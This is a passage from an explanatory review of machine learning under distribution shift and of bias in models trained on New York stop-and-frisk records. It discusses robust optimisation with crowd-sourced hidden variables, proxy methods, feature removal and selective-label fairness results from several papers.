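A model can be trained to withstand such changes to some extent if the analyst has another source of information about the missing variable. Srivastava and colleagues asked people what else might explain the outcome of each stop. A model trained using their answers was 62% accurate in Brooklyn, compared with 60.5% for one trained in the ordinary way. The gain is small, and part of it may come from facts on the stop form that the people saw and the model didn't. Most other methods need a record of the variable, or of something closely related to it, and several often do no better than ordinary training.

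### Training for the worst mix of cases

Ordinary training looks for the model with the lowest average loss, where the loss measures how far a prediction is from the outcome. A model can have a low average loss and still do badly on a small group. Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) instead tries to lower the loss on whichever subpopulation the model handles worst:

min_θ max_Q E_Q[ loss(θ; x, y) ]

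Here θ stands for the model's weights, and Q can be any subpopulation that makes up more than a fraction α of the training data. A model that performs well on every such subpopulation should also perform well in a new place whose cases resemble one of them.

The result depends heavily on which groups the method includes. If it can select cases by outcome as well as by features, the model is trained for situations that would never occur. In the invented example with places A and B, the 2,000 pooled stops include 120 that found weapons. With α at 20%, the worst group has about 400 stops and can include all 120 of them. Its hit rate is then 30%, although neither place has a rate above 10%. If the loss just counts mistakes, the worst group consists of cases the model got wrong, which gives very little guidance on how to improve the model.

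The method is too optimistic if it selects cases only by their features. The hit rate for ticked stops then stays at 3.6% however the method mixes ticked and unticked stops, so the model isn't trained for ticked stops that come mostly from place A. This version assumes covariate shift, meaning that the hit rate for stops with the same features stays the same, and that assumption fails when place is hidden.

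Srivastava and colleagues select cases by their features x and the hidden variable c. Their method, UV-DRO (the UV stands for "unmeasured variables"), minimises:

min_θ max_Q E_{(x,c)~Q}[ E[ loss(θ; x, y) | x, c ] ]

where p_train(x, c) = a·Q(x, c) + (1 − a)·Q′(x, c), with a > α

The inner average keeps the outcomes for each combination of x and c as they were in training. The method can therefore account for a city where 90% of stops come from A, but not one where officers in A find weapons three times as often. This is reasonable only if the chance of the outcome given x and c stays the same.

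The inner average is difficult to calculate in practice. If c is a written sentence, almost every combination of x and c occurs only once, so the average is just the loss on a single stop and the method is again equivalent to selecting by outcome. Srivastava and colleagues avoid this by assuming that similar stops have similar average losses. Their algorithm can transfer loss between stops, with a penalty that grows with the distance between their features and between their answers. A cluster of bad predictions therefore has much more influence than a single bad prediction surrounded by good ones.

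### Asking people what the records leave out

The finished model uses only x, so nobody has to know c when making a prediction. Training needs only plausible values of c for past cases. Srivastava and colleagues obtained these by showing people the features and outcome of each case and asking what else might explain the outcome. In their motivating example, a model predicts heart disease from obesity. A doctor who sees a thin patient with severe heart disease might suggest that the patient smokes. Enough such suggestions would show that obesity could be a poor predictor in a clinic where many patients smoke.

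People must see the outcome for this to work. In the two-place example, 36 of the 1,000 ticked stops found a weapon, 20 of them in A. Someone who knows both places and sees the outcome should guess A for 56% of the ticked stops with a weapon and 19% of those without one. On average, these guesses reproduce the true hit rates of 10% in A and 2% in B. Someone who saw only the tick would guess A 20% of the time whatever the outcome. The hit rate would then average 3.6% both for stops guessed to be in A and for those guessed to be in B, so changing the proportions of A and B would make no difference.

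Srivastava and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation based on their example of patients who lie about pregnancy. The model learned to rely on the clinical measurement when they drew c using the outcome, but it was no more robust than before when they drew c from the features alone.

The answers don't have to name the true variable. Srivastava and colleagues proved a limit on how much worse a model trained on the answers can be than the best model trained on the real c:

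extra worst-case loss ≤ (K_f·K_g − 1)·R* + (L·M/α)·(A_f·K_g + A_g)

R* is the lowest achievable worst-case loss with the real variable. The K terms measure how much distances stretch when translating between the answers and the real variable, and the A terms measure how much the two still differ after translation. M is the largest possible loss, and L limits how quickly the average loss can change between similar cases. Answers that never mention Brooklyn could therefore help if they were alike for Brooklyn stops and different for Manhattan ones. But no one can calculate the K and A terms without knowing c, so the formula can't show in advance whether a set of answers is good enough.

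Srivastava and colleagues recruited people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks. Each person annotated many cases, which reduced differences in wording. The researchers used a program to convert each free-text answer into a list of numbers, so that similar sentences had similar numbers. They then averaged the distances between these lists over two sets of answers.

The method worked fairly well on handwritten digits. Of the 4,000 training images, 10% were upside down and another 10% were partly covered, while all the test images were upside down. Accuracy was 43% with ordinary training, 48% when the method used the crowd's answers and 52% when it used the true rotations. Shuffling the crowd's answers between images reduced accuracy to 42%. This task was easier than explaining a police stop, because anyone told that an image shows a 9 can see whether it is upside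 down.

### From Manhattan to Brooklyn

For the police experiment, Srivastava and colleagues used New York stops from 2003 to 2014. The model predicted whether a stop ended in arrest from 27 observations (26 according to an appendix) that officers gave as reasons for the stop, such as furtive movements or the outline of a weapon. The hidden variable was the borough. Officers do record it, but the researchers withheld it from the model so that they could compare the crowd's answers with the truth.

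Most training stops came from Manhattan, and all test stops came from Brooklyn. In one set of experiments, the method was given the true borough of each training stop, and Brooklyn's share of the training data varied from 10% to 60%. For most of these shares, accuracy was just under four points higher than with ordinary training. The other two worst-case methods, one selecting cases by features and outcome and the other by features alone, did worse than ordinary training.

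For the crowd experiment, Srivastava and colleagues trained on 2,000 stops and fixed Brooklyn's share at 20%, or about 400 stops. Participants saw the officer's observations, the stopped person's race and gender, and whether the stop ended in arrest. They then explained in their own words why they thought the officer had made the stop and why it had or had not led to an arrest. One participant attributed an arrest to involvement in drug dealing. Another said that a Black man had been stopped, but not arrested, because the person who reported him was racist.

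With these answers, accuracy rose from 60.5% to 62%. Srivastava and colleagues call this nearly half of the gain from knowing the true borough, but 1.5 points is closer to two fifths of the gain of just under four points that they report for most shares. The other worst-case methods again did no better than ordinary training. Randomly shuffled answers gave no gain, and accuracy fell roughly in proportion to the number of answers shuffled, which suggests that the improvement depended on matching the right answer to each stop.

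The experimenters presumably used roughly equal numbers of arrests and non-arrests, in which case guessing would score 50%. Without that balancing, an accuracy of about 60% would be poor. Only about 6% of stops between 2008 and 2012 ended in arrest, so a model that always predicted "no arrest" would have been right about 94% of the time. The experimenters don't say how many test stops they used. With 1,000, each accuracy would have a standard error of about 1.5 percentage points, as large as the gain, although testing both models on the same stops would make the comparison somewhat more precise.

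### What did the answers capture?

Srivastava and colleagues doubted that people could guess the borough from an officer's observations, but hoped their answers would reflect social conditions that differed between boroughs. To check, they added the words in the answers to their model for telling Manhattan stops from Brooklyn ones. Its accuracy rose from 61.3% to 64.8%, compared with 65.9% when they added the arrest label instead.

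The researchers conclude that the answers provided information about location that the features did not. This is true, but the arrest label alone provided more, and every participant had just seen it when they answered. The participants knew nothing about a particular stop except what the researchers showed them, so anything their answers revealed about its location must have come from the observations, the arrest label, or the person's race and gender.

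The words that best predicted each borough fit this explanation. "Gang", "armed", "weapon" and "witness" predicted Manhattan, while "unrelated", "discrimination" and "cleared" predicted Brooklyn. People would naturally use words like "armed" to explain why someone was arrested and words like "cleared" to explain why someone wasn't. If similar stops ended in arrest more often in Manhattan, the answers would differ between the boroughs even if the people writing them knew nothing about either.

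Race and gender may also have contributed. The model apparently didn't receive either, since the appendix lists only the officers' observations as features. But the form already recorded race, and if the racial mix of stops differed between boroughs, answers that mentioned race could have given the training method a rough substitute for location.

The answers probably contained more information than the arrest label, though. If they had only repeated the label, selecting cases by features and answers would have been almost the same as selecting them by features and outcome, which didn't improve accuracy. The method also needs people to know which kinds of stops belong together, not new facts about individual stops. They may know this even if nobody could tell from their answers where a given stop took place.

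Randomly shuffling all the answers can't show whether the gain came from people's insight, because it also breaks the answers' link with race, gender and arrest. A better test would shuffle answers only among stops with the same race, gender and arrest label. If the gain remained, these recorded facts would be enough to explain it. Another test would use no human answers and measure the distance between stops from the recorded facts alone.

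Researchers have since tried using language models to suggest missing variables. *Mitigating Hidden Confounding by Progressive Confounder Imputation via Large Language Models* (2025) describes a method that prompts a model to name one more factor that affects both a treatment and its outcome. The model then chooses a type of probability distribution for the factor, because asking it directly for values often produced unusable data. This method estimates causal effects and doesn't train predictors for new places. For stop records, a language model would face the same limit as the crowd, since it could use general knowledge but its only information about each stop would be what was on the form.

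### Why did the Bronx test find no gain?

The experiments with the true borough suggest that a model can do better in Brooklyn if its training accounts for location. But when Koh and colleagues trained a model only on Bronx stops, it was no more precise in the Bronx than a model trained on the whole city. Several differences between the studies could explain the discrepancy.

The choice of label probably matters. Koh and colleagues predicted whether officers found a weapon, while Srivastava and colleagues predicted arrests. An arrest depends partly on the officer's discretion and local policy, so two boroughs could have different arrest rates for the same observations even if officers found weapons equally often.

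The features differed too. Koh and colleagues studied only weapon stops, and their features included whether a radio call had prompted the stop and whether the officer was in uniform. Srivastava and colleagues used stops for any suspected crime but kept only the officers' observations as features, which made the suspected crime another hidden variable. If Manhattan had more stops for drug dealing and Brooklyn more for trespassing, the same observations could lead to arrest at different rates in the two boroughs, and taking account of the borough would partly correct for this.

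The two studies also measured success differently. Suppose a model trained mostly in Manhattan predicts a 55% chance of arrest for a type of stop that leads to arrest 45% of the time in Brooklyn. With a 50% cut-off, it predicts an arrest for these Brooklyn stops and is right 45% of the time, while a model with the correct rate would predict no arrest and be right 55% of the time. Koh and colleagues instead adjusted each model's threshold until it recovered 60% of the weapons in the test data. This adjustment would hide the error if a model's probabilities were all too high by a similar amount, because the stops would stay in the same order.

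Finally, the training data differed in size and composition. The citywide model had about 20,000 Bronx stops to learn from, compared with about 400 Brooklyn stops in the crowd experiment, so it had much less to gain from more local data. But a shortage of Brooklyn stops can't easily explain the whole gain in the experiments with the true borough. If it did, the gain should have shrunk as the share of Brooklyn stops rose, but it was similar for most shares. Part of the gain may therefore have come from other features of the method, such as its smoothing or its stronger penalty on large weights. Shuffling the true boroughs would have tested this, but Srivastava and colleagues report shuffling only the crowd's answers.

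The most useful experiment would apply the Bronx test to the Brooklyn data. One model would train on 2,000 Brooklyn stops and another on 2,000 stops, 80% of them from Manhattan. Both would use ordinary training, with the same observations as features and arrest as the label. If the Brooklyn model were about four points more accurate in Brooklyn, the boroughs would differ in a way that a robust method could correct. Researchers could then change the label, the features and the measure one at a time to see which change made the difference disappear. If the Brooklyn model did no better, the reported gain would need another explanation.

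### Methods for recorded groups

When the records include the borough, or another variable that might shift, an analyst can use group DRO:

min_θ max_g E[ loss(θ; x, y) | group g ]

Researchers usually form the groups from the label and the variable behind the spurious correlation. *Mitigating Spurious Correlation via Distributionally Robust Learning with Hierarchical Ambiguity Sets* (2025) uses the example of photographs in which most waterbirds appear against water. The four groups are waterbirds and landbirds, each on water or on land, and a model trained the ordinary way does badly on waterbirds on land. For weapon stops, the groups might be armed and unarmed people in each borough. The method protects only against changes in the mix of these groups, so it might not protect against a new patrol policy within a borough.

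Small groups cause another problem. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) explains that a large neural network can memorise the few cases in a small group while still relying on the spurious feature everywhere else. Its training loss is then low for every group, so the method has nothing left to correct. In a borough with 400 stops and a hit rate of 3%, the model would have only 12 armed people to learn from. A logistic regression with a few dozen features is less able to memorise them, but any estimate from 12 cases is very uncertain.

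Invariant risk minimisation, or IRM, also needs data from several recorded settings. It looks for a summary of the features for which the same prediction rule is best in every setting. This assumes that some relationship between the recorded features and the outcome stays the same everywhere. The two-place example has no such relationship. The hit rate for ticked stops is 10% in A and 2% in B, so no rule that uses only the tick can be best in both. IRM is also hard to put into practice. *Robust Invariant Representation Learning by Distribution Extrapolation* (2025) found that IRM's most widely used approximation doesn't reliably produce invariant predictions and can overfit to spurious features.

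Recent comparisons give little reason to prefer either method. Reddy and colleagues tested them on eight tabular datasets from areas such as health and income. In *DeconDTN-Toolkit*, Tan, Sheng and colleagues (2026) tested 18 methods on clinical notes and online hate speech. In their training data, the outcome was about four times as common in one source of text as in the other, and in the test data the ratio was reversed.

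| Training method | Average accuracy in a new setting, tables (Reddy and colleagues) | Worst group's accuracy after the reversal, text (Tan and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 77.0% with XGBoost, 73.3% with a neural network | 57% |
| Group DRO | 72.3% | 57% |
| IRM | 64.9% | 59% |
| Repeating cases from small groups | – | 64% |
| Discarding cases from large groups | – | 65% |

XGBoost, which combines many small decision trees, did best on the tables. Reddy and colleagues averaged over five random settings for each method, which may be unfair to methods that need careful tuning. But Tan and colleagues tuned each method separately, and group DRO still did no better than ordinary training. *Realistic Evaluation of TabPFN v2 in Open Environments* (2025) found that XGBoost was also more accurate than TabPFN v2, a newer pretrained model, on tables with distribution shifts, especially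 when the chance of the outcome given the features had changed.

The best results in the text experiments came from removing the link between source and outcome before training. In the two-place example, an analyst could discard 800 of the 980 unarmed stops from B at random. B would then have 20 weapons in 200 stops, the same 10% rate as A. Across both places, the remaining data would show weapons in 36 of 360 ticked stops and 84 of 840 unticked ones. Both rates are 10%, so the tick no longer appears to predict whether officers find a weapon. But the model would now predict a 10% chance for every stop in B, where the true rate is 2%, so the analyst would still need to lower the predictions before using them there.

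Balancing discards a lot of data when the variable has many values, because the rarest combination limits how much can be kept. With 75 precincts and few weapons in some of them, it would discard most of the stop records. Tan and colleagues also recommend testing a model on artificial mixes before using it. In their experiments, the worst group's accuracy fell in a nearly straight line as the test data moved further from the training mix, and accuracy on familiar data was a poor guide to the size of the fall. A police researcher could run the same test by resampling test stops to widen or narrow the gap in arrest rates between boroughs.

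### Using a proxy for the hidden cause

Tan and colleagues state that if a variable is entirely hidden and has no proxy, an analyst can't use the data to identify a change in its relationship with the outcome. With a proxy, the analyst may be able to correct for changes in how common each value of the hidden variable is. *Transferring Causal Effects using Proxies* (2025) explains that such methods usually look for a bridge function instead of trying to reconstruct the hidden variable. A bridge function is a function of the features and the proxy whose average gives the right prediction in every setting.

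Suppose radio calls prompt 70% of stops in place A and 20% in place B, and that within each place they are unrelated to ticks and weapons. For ticked stops, the bridge function needs one value for radio-call stops, h₁, and another for the rest, h₀:

0.7·h₁ + 0.3·h₀ = 10%

0.2·h₁ + 0.8·h₀ = 2%

The solution is h₁ = 14.8% and h₀ = −1.2%. Only their average has a meaning, and neither is a probability for individual stops. An analyst who didn't know about A and B could find the same values from two boroughs that mixed them in different proportions, since each borough gives one equation of this form. In a third borough where 90% of stops came from A, about 54.6% of ticked stops would begin with a radio call. Without knowing the outcome of any stop there, the analyst would correctly predict a hit rate for ticked stops of 14.8% × 0.546 − 1.2% × 0.454, or 7.5%.

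The calculation fails if radio calls are equally common in A and B, because the proxy contains no information about place. It also fails if the new borough has a third kind of place that the proxy can't distinguish from the others, or if dispatchers there send officers out for different reasons. Many proxy methods assume "completeness", which roughly means that the proxy can distinguish every relevant change in the hidden variable. *Point-Identification of a Robust Predictor Under Latent Shift with Imperfect Proxies* relaxes this assumption by using training settings that differ enough from one another.

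Its experiments show how much a poor proxy can increase a model's error. In a fully simulated test with the largest shift, an earlier proxy method had a mean squared error of 1.09, compared with 0.73 for ordinary training on a few labelled cases from the new setting and 0.40 for the new method. The errors were closer together in a test with census features, at 0.150 for the earlier method, 0.158 for ordinary training and 0.132 for the new method. The researchers generated the hidden variable, the proxy and the outcome themselves in both tests, so the results show what happens when the method's assumptions hold. The new method could also choose which cases to collect proxies for, while the others received a random selection.

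The same paper mentions the annotations from Srivastava and colleagues as an example of a noisy proxy, but they don't fit well with its assumption that the proxy carries no further information about the features once the hidden variable is known. The annotators had just read the features and the outcome, so their answers depended directly on both. A radio call is a better candidate because it happened before the officer filled in the form, although it may still affect what the officer observes and ticks.

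An analyst with no usable proxy can still estimate how much harm an omitted variable could do. *Omitted Variable Bias in Language Models Under Distribution Shift* (2026) shows that correcting only for visible changes can lead to overestimates of how well a language model will perform in a new setting. It derives bounds that depend on how strong the omitted variables are. If outcomes from the new setting later become available, the analyst can reverse the calculation to estimate that strength.

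### Adding the missing feature or dropping the suspect one

In New York, the most direct remedy for a hidden borough is to give the model each stop's location, which the form records as a precinct and map coordinates. The model can then learn a separate arrest rate for each area and weight the same tick-box differently from one area to another. Like Nastl and Hardt, Reddy and colleagues found that non-causal features generally helped in new settings. XGBoost's average accuracy rose from 69.9% with only clearly causal features to 77.0% with all features. A neural network's rose from 69.7% to 73.8% when they added arguably causal features, but fell to 73.3% when they added the rest.

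Analysts often do the opposite and delete a feature they don't trust. In the original two-place example, deleting the tick-box would do no harm, because it has no predictive value within either place. In the version where ticked stops have a higher hit rate in each place but a lower one overall, deleting it would remove useful information along with the misleading correlation.

*Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that deleting a feature can reduce accuracy even when the other features fully determine the outcome. Suppose the outcome is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the suspect feature is s = z₁ + k·z₂. The only training case has z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 0, so s = 1 and y = 2. Many models fit this case perfectly, and training picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights. Without s, that model gives z₁ a weight of 2 and z₂ a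 weight of 0. With s, it gives z₁ and s a weight of 1 each. Since s contains k·z₂, this effectively gives z₂ a weight of k. The true weight is 2, so using s helps if k is between 0 and 4 and hurts if k is outside that range. The training case can't show which is true, because its z₂ is 0.

The effect differs between groups. In one experiment, Khani and Liang trained a model to predict from photographs whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick, with and without a feature for wearing earrings:

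| Celebrity wears | Share of photographs | Accuracy with the earrings feature | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Earrings only | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Lipstick only | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All photographs | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Removing the earrings feature lowered overall accuracy by one point but greatly raised it for the small group where the correlation was misleading. Khani and Liang recovered most of the lost accuracy with self-training. They used the full model to label 50,000 unlabelled photographs, then trained a model without the earrings feature on both the real and the predicted labels. Overall accuracy rose to 83.2%, and accuracy for people wearing only earrings stayed at 58.7%.

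Khani and Liang's mathematical result applies when a model has more features than training cases, and in another of their experiments the gap between models with and without the suspect feature shrank as they added data. The result should therefore matter little for a model with 29 features trained on tens of thousands of stops. Their finding about substitute features may matter more. When they removed a second suspect feature, hair colour, the model relied more on earrings, and accuracy for people wearing only earrings fell from 37.0% to 33.3%. Police data contain many such substitutes, including the precinct, which a model can use in place of a deleted race column.

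## Does a model trained on biased stops repeat the bias?

A model can repeat officers' bias or partly reverse it, depending on how officers chose people and what the model predicts. Kallus and Zhou (2018), in *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data*, adjusted a weapon classifier so that it targeted innocent people of every race at the same rate in New York's stop records. They estimated that it would still target innocent Black and Hispanic people more often than innocent white people in the city as a whole. Rambachan and Roth (2020), in *Bias In, Bias Out?*, proved that a model trained on officers' searches may predict lower risk for a group the more biased the officers are against it. Both results can be true because the papers make different assumptions about what officers noticed, and because the first compares error rates between races while the second compares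 predictions at different levels of officer bias.

### Outcomes that depend on someone's choice

Both papers deal with selective labels. A stop form can show whether someone carried a weapon only if an officer stopped and checked them. Lakkaraju and colleagues formalised the problem for machine learning in 2017, using bail as their main example. As *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains, when a judge detains a defendant before trial, no one can learn whether the defendant would have returned to court. Medical researchers have long studied a similar problem called "verification bias", which *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) traces to a 1983 paper by Begg and Greenes. If doctors give the definitive test only to patients they already suspect are ill, their records misrepresent the accuracy of a cheaper test.

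The damage depends on whether the recorded facts explain the choice. Statisticians say that outcomes are "missing at random" if, among people with the same recorded facts x, those with a known outcome are as likely to be armed as everyone else:

P(armed | x, outcome known) = P(armed | x)

The name is a little misleading, because officers needn't choose whom to stop at random. They could stop far more people in one precinct than in another without breaking the condition, as long as the records include the precinct. The condition fails if officers also act on something that predicts a weapon and isn't on the form, such as a tip. Kallus and Zhou assume the condition holds, while Rambachan and Roth's result requires it to fail.

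### Equal errors among the people police stopped

Kallus and Zhou used two fairness criteria that Hardt, Price and Srebro proposed in 2016. Let Y be 1 for an innocent person, meaning here someone without a weapon, and 0 for an armed one. Let Ŷ be 1 if the classifier leaves the person alone. Equal opportunity requires innocent people in every group a to have the same chance of being left alone:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 1, group a) is the same for every a

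Equalised odds adds the same requirement for armed people:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = 0, group a) is the same for every a

A developer can achieve equal opportunity by giving each group its own threshold. Suppose a threshold of 5% wrongly targets 11% of innocent white people and 15% of innocent Black people. The developer would raise the threshold for Black people until their figure also fell to 11%. Equalised odds is harder to satisfy and may require the classifier to make some decisions at random. A developer needs outcomes to check either criterion, and so can check it only for people whom police have already stopped.

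For their New York example, Kallus and Zhou trained a logistic regression on weapon stops. Its features included the precinct, the person's sex and 30 indicators of the officer's reasons for suspicion. They adjusted one version for equal opportunity and another for equalised odds, then estimated how often each would wrongly target innocent people in the city:

| Group | Equal opportunity, stop records | Equal opportunity, city | Equalised odds, stop records | Equalised odds, city |
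|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 11% | 11% | 14% | 15% |
| Black | 11% | 14% | 14% | 17% |
| Black Hispanic | 11% | 15% | 14% | 19% |
| White Hispanic | 11% | 20% | 14% | 22% |
| Other | 11% | 16% | 14% | 17% |

Under equalised odds, the classifier also missed 20% of armed people in every group in the stop records. Across the city, it missed an estimated 22% of armed white people and 12% of armed white Hispanic people. White people were therefore less likely to be searched if they were innocent and more likely to avoid a search if they were armed.

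### How equal rates become unequal

In an invented example, a classifier wrongly targets 20% of innocent people in the North precinct and 5% in the South precinct, whatever their race. In the stop records, 40% of the innocent people of each race come from North, so the overall rate is 11% for both groups. But in the city, 40% of white residents and 70% of Black residents live in North, so the rate is still 11% for white people but 15.5% for Black people. The gap appears only because a larger share of Black people come from North in the city than in the stop records.

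To put this in general terms, let F_a^stop(θ) be the share of innocent people in group a whom the classifier wrongly targets at threshold θ in the stop records, and let F_a^city(θ) be the same share in the city. The difference is:

Δ_a(θ) = F_a^stop(θ) − F_a^city(θ)

The adjustment makes the first term equal for all groups. The gap that remains between groups a and b in the city is therefore:

F_b^city(θ_b) − F_a^city(θ_a) = Δ_a(θ_a) − Δ_b(θ_b)

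In the example, Δ is 0 for white people and −4.5 points for Black people, which leaves a gap of 4.5 points against Black people.

Kallus and Zhou use this equation to work out when the adjustment must fail. Suppose that, at every threshold, the model is at least as likely to flag innocent white people whom police stopped as innocent white people in general. Suppose also that it is no more likely to flag innocent Black people whom police stopped than innocent Black people in general. Then Δ is never negative for white people and never positive for Black people, so no equal-opportunity threshold can leave Black people better off than white people. At least one such threshold leaves them worse off, unless the stopped and general populations have the same distribution of scores. This kind of comparison between whole distributions is called stochastic dominance. Kallus and Zhou call the situation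 "disparate benefit of the doubt", because officers stopped white people only if they looked suspicious but didn't apply the same standard to Black people.

They accept that this condition is probably too strong, because competent officers would stop people who looked riskier than average in both groups. A weaker condition is that the difference Δ is larger for white people than for Black people throughout some range of thresholds. This is enough to ensure that any adjusted classifier with both thresholds in that range will disadvantage Black people.

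Prejudice in who gets stopped doesn't by itself make a model repeat the bias. If the chance of a stop depended only on race, the people stopped would be a representative sample of each race, so equal error rates in the records would also hold across the city, even if officers stopped ten times as many Black people. Which group is disadvantaged can also depend on who is missing from the data. In a test on credit-card data, Kallus and Zhou removed the 10% of cardholders with the lowest incomes from the training data, and adjusted classifiers then disadvantaged younger people. When they instead removed the 10% with the lowest income per dependent, the classifiers disadvantaged older people.

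*Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift* (2026) proves that equalised odds is also preserved when only the share of positive cases in each group changes. For weapons, this would require the recorded features of armed people in each racial group to have the same distribution in the city as in the stop records, and the same for unarmed people. The two-precinct example does not meet this condition because innocent Black people in the stop records are split between the precincts differently from innocent Black residents of the city.

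### Reweighting the stops to match the city

To estimate error rates in the city, an analyst can give each stop a weight that reflects how common people like that are in the target population:

w(x, a) = P(x, a | city) / P(x, a | stop records)

The estimated share of innocent people in group a whom the classifier wrongly targets is then:

(sum of w over innocent people it targets) / (sum of w over all innocent people)

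In the two-precinct example, Black people from North make up 40% of the Black people in the records and 70% of Black residents, so each gets a weight of 1.75. Those from South get a weight of 0.5. The weighted rate is 0.4 × 1.75 × 20% + 0.6 × 0.5 × 5%, or 15.5%, which matches the true rate in the city. (The weights here use each race's own totals, which gives the same answer within a race.)

Kallus and Zhou took the number of residents of each race in each precinct from census survey data for 2010. They capped the weights at 10 so that a handful of stops couldn't dominate the result. But a group with 2% of the city's residents and 0.1% of its stops should have a weight of 20, so the cap makes it count for half as much as it should.

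The estimates also depend on outcomes being missing at random. Kallus and Zhou consider this reasonable because whoever makes the selection can't see the outcome in advance. But the assumption fails if an officer stops someone because of an unrecorded clue that they are armed, even if the officer isn't certain.

Their next assumption is harder to accept. The census doesn't record suspicious behaviour, so they assumed that, within each precinct and race, residents have the same mix of other features as the people officers stopped. Black residents of a precinct would then show a "suspicious bulge" as often as the Black people officers stopped there. But officers had to give a reason for every stop, and most residents on most days would give them no reason to make one. The 20% figure is therefore closer to an estimate of what would happen if police spread their stops across precincts and races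 in proportion to residents but kept stopping the same kinds of people in each place. It doesn't measure how many innocent white Hispanic New Yorkers the model would target if police applied it to every passer-by.

The rise from 11% to 20% has another problem. Because the weights depend only on precinct and race, a group's rate can rise only if the classifier targets more innocent people in the precincts that gain weight. For each group, those are the precincts where police made few stops relative to the number of residents. Officers there may have waited for stronger evidence before stopping someone and so found weapons more often, which would lead the model to rate people in those precincts as riskier. If so, some of the estimated disparity comes from officers' unrecorded judgement rather than from real differences in risk between residents.

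### When more bias lowers a group's predicted risk

Unrecorded judgement is central to Rambachan and Roth's model. An officer sees the recorded facts x and some unrecorded clues u, works out the chance p(x, u) that a person has contraband, and searches if:

p(x, u) ≥ c − τR

Here R is 1 for Black people and 0 for white people, c is the threshold for white people, and τ is the officer's bias. A larger τ means officers search Black people on weaker evidence. The model learns to predict contraband from x and race, using only data on the people officers searched.

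Suppose a group of pedestrians have the same recorded facts apart from race. For both races, their true chances of carrying a weapon are spread evenly between 0% and 20%, so the average is 10%. Officers can tell who is riskier, and they search white people whose chance is above 10% and Black people whose chance is above 5%. The average chance is then 15% among the white people searched and 12.5% among the Black people searched, and a model trained on these searches would predict those figures. Both predictions are too high, but the one for Black people is closer to the true average of 10%. If officers had used the 10% threshold for everyone, the model would have predicted 15% for both races.

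The general proof follows the same reasoning. Let m be the average risk among people of one race with recorded facts x, and let u* be the amount by which the unrecorded clues raise or lower a particular person's risk. Officers search when u* is above a cutoff, so the model learns:

predicted risk = m + E[ u* | u* ≥ c − τR − m ]

More bias lowers officers' cutoff for searching Black people. This lowers the model's predicted risk for Black people or leaves it unchanged, because the average of the values above a cutoff can't rise when the cutoff falls. It doesn't affect the prediction for white people. Rambachan and Roth call this "bias reversal". If a police department used the model to search everyone above a fixed predicted risk, more bias in its officers' past searches would lead it to search fewer Black people, or the same number.

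The result depends on the unrecorded clues. If officers used only x and race, u* would be zero for everyone and bias would not affect the predictions. If officers were so biased that they searched every Black person, the model would get an accurate average of 10% for Black people, because officers would no longer be selecting which Black people to search.

The result also holds if officers' judgement contains some random error, provided the errors are unrelated to the clues or the outcome and have a suitably shaped distribution. It applies to hiring too. A manager biased against Black applicants hires only the strongest of them, so a model trained on employees' performance predicts that Black applicants will do well. As the bias grows, the prediction becomes more favourable but less accurate.

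### Labels that pass the bias on

A different label can reverse the conclusion. With the same invented pedestrians, the model's predictions would be:

| What the model learns to predict | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| A weapon, using searched people only | 15% | 12.5% |
| Whether officers search the person | 50% | 75% |
| A weapon, counting unsearched people as unarmed | 7.5% | 9.4% |

Officers search half of the white people and three quarters of the Black people, so a model of their decisions copies the bias. The last row is the share searched multiplied by the hit rate. Black people appear riskier in that row because officers searched more of them and so found more weapons. Rambachan and Roth prove that, for both of these labels, more bias against Black people raises the predictions for them or leaves those predictions unchanged.

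Anyone who uses New York's stop records could accidentally treat people who were never frisked as unarmed, because the "weapon found" field is 0 for them too. In a model trained on such data, stopping Black people on less suspicion would therefore tend to lower their predicted risk, while frisking them on less suspicion would tend to raise it.

Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels*, give a formula for the distortion that results from filling in missing outcomes. If r is the share of a group without an outcome and e is the average error in the values filled in, then for groups 1 and 0:

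apparent gap = true gap + (r₁e₁ − r₀e₀)

In the example, a quarter of Black people have no outcome. Their true average risk is 2.5%, so recording the missing outcomes as zero lowers the average for all Black people by about 0.6 points. Half of white people have no outcome, and their average risk is 5%, so the same substitution lowers the white average by 2.5 points. This creates an apparent gap of about 1.9 points, although the true gap is zero. A good prediction would be a better substitute than zero, but the formula shows that errors in one group can still create a gap.

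Bias in past human decisions also affects models outside policing. *Mitigating Label Bias with Interpretable Rubric Embeddings* (2026) shows that models trained on evaluations of past applicants can inherit and even amplify the evaluators' bias. Removing mentions of gender from the text may not help, because traces of gender remain in the text's numerical summaries. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025) found that distorted labels harmed fairness considerably more than having too few people from the disadvantaged group. Both findings fit Rambachan and Roth's distinction between bias that changes the label and bias that changes only who is in the data.

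### The simulation on New York searches

Rambachan and Roth checked their results using New York searches of white and Black people from 2008 to 2013. They used the reasons on the form as the unrecorded clues, giving them to the simulated officers but not to the final model. The recorded facts were the person's age, sex and build, and the time and place of the stop.

They first used half of the searches to train a logistic regression that predicted contraband from all this information, including the officer's reasons. They then applied it to the other half and treated any search with a predicted chance below a threshold as if it had never happened. They varied the thresholds for white and Black people to create data sets with different amounts of bias. Half of the people remained "searched" in every data set, while the Black share of those searches ranged from 80% to 95%. Finally, they trained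 new models on each data set, leaving out the officers' reasons.

As the simulated bias grew, fewer Black people were in the top half of predicted contraband risk. When the model predicted the search itself, or counted unsearched people as carrying nothing, more Black people were in the top half. The results matched the theory for all three labels.

The simulation shows that the effect can appear with a realistic mix of people and places. It doesn't show that real officers produced the effect, because the researchers programmed the simulated officers to follow the threshold rule. Real officers had already searched everyone in the data, so we can't use the simulation to draw conclusions about people whom police left alone. Keeping the number of searches fixed probably made the effect look larger, because lowering the threshold for Black people meant raising it for white people, which increased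 white people's predicted risk.

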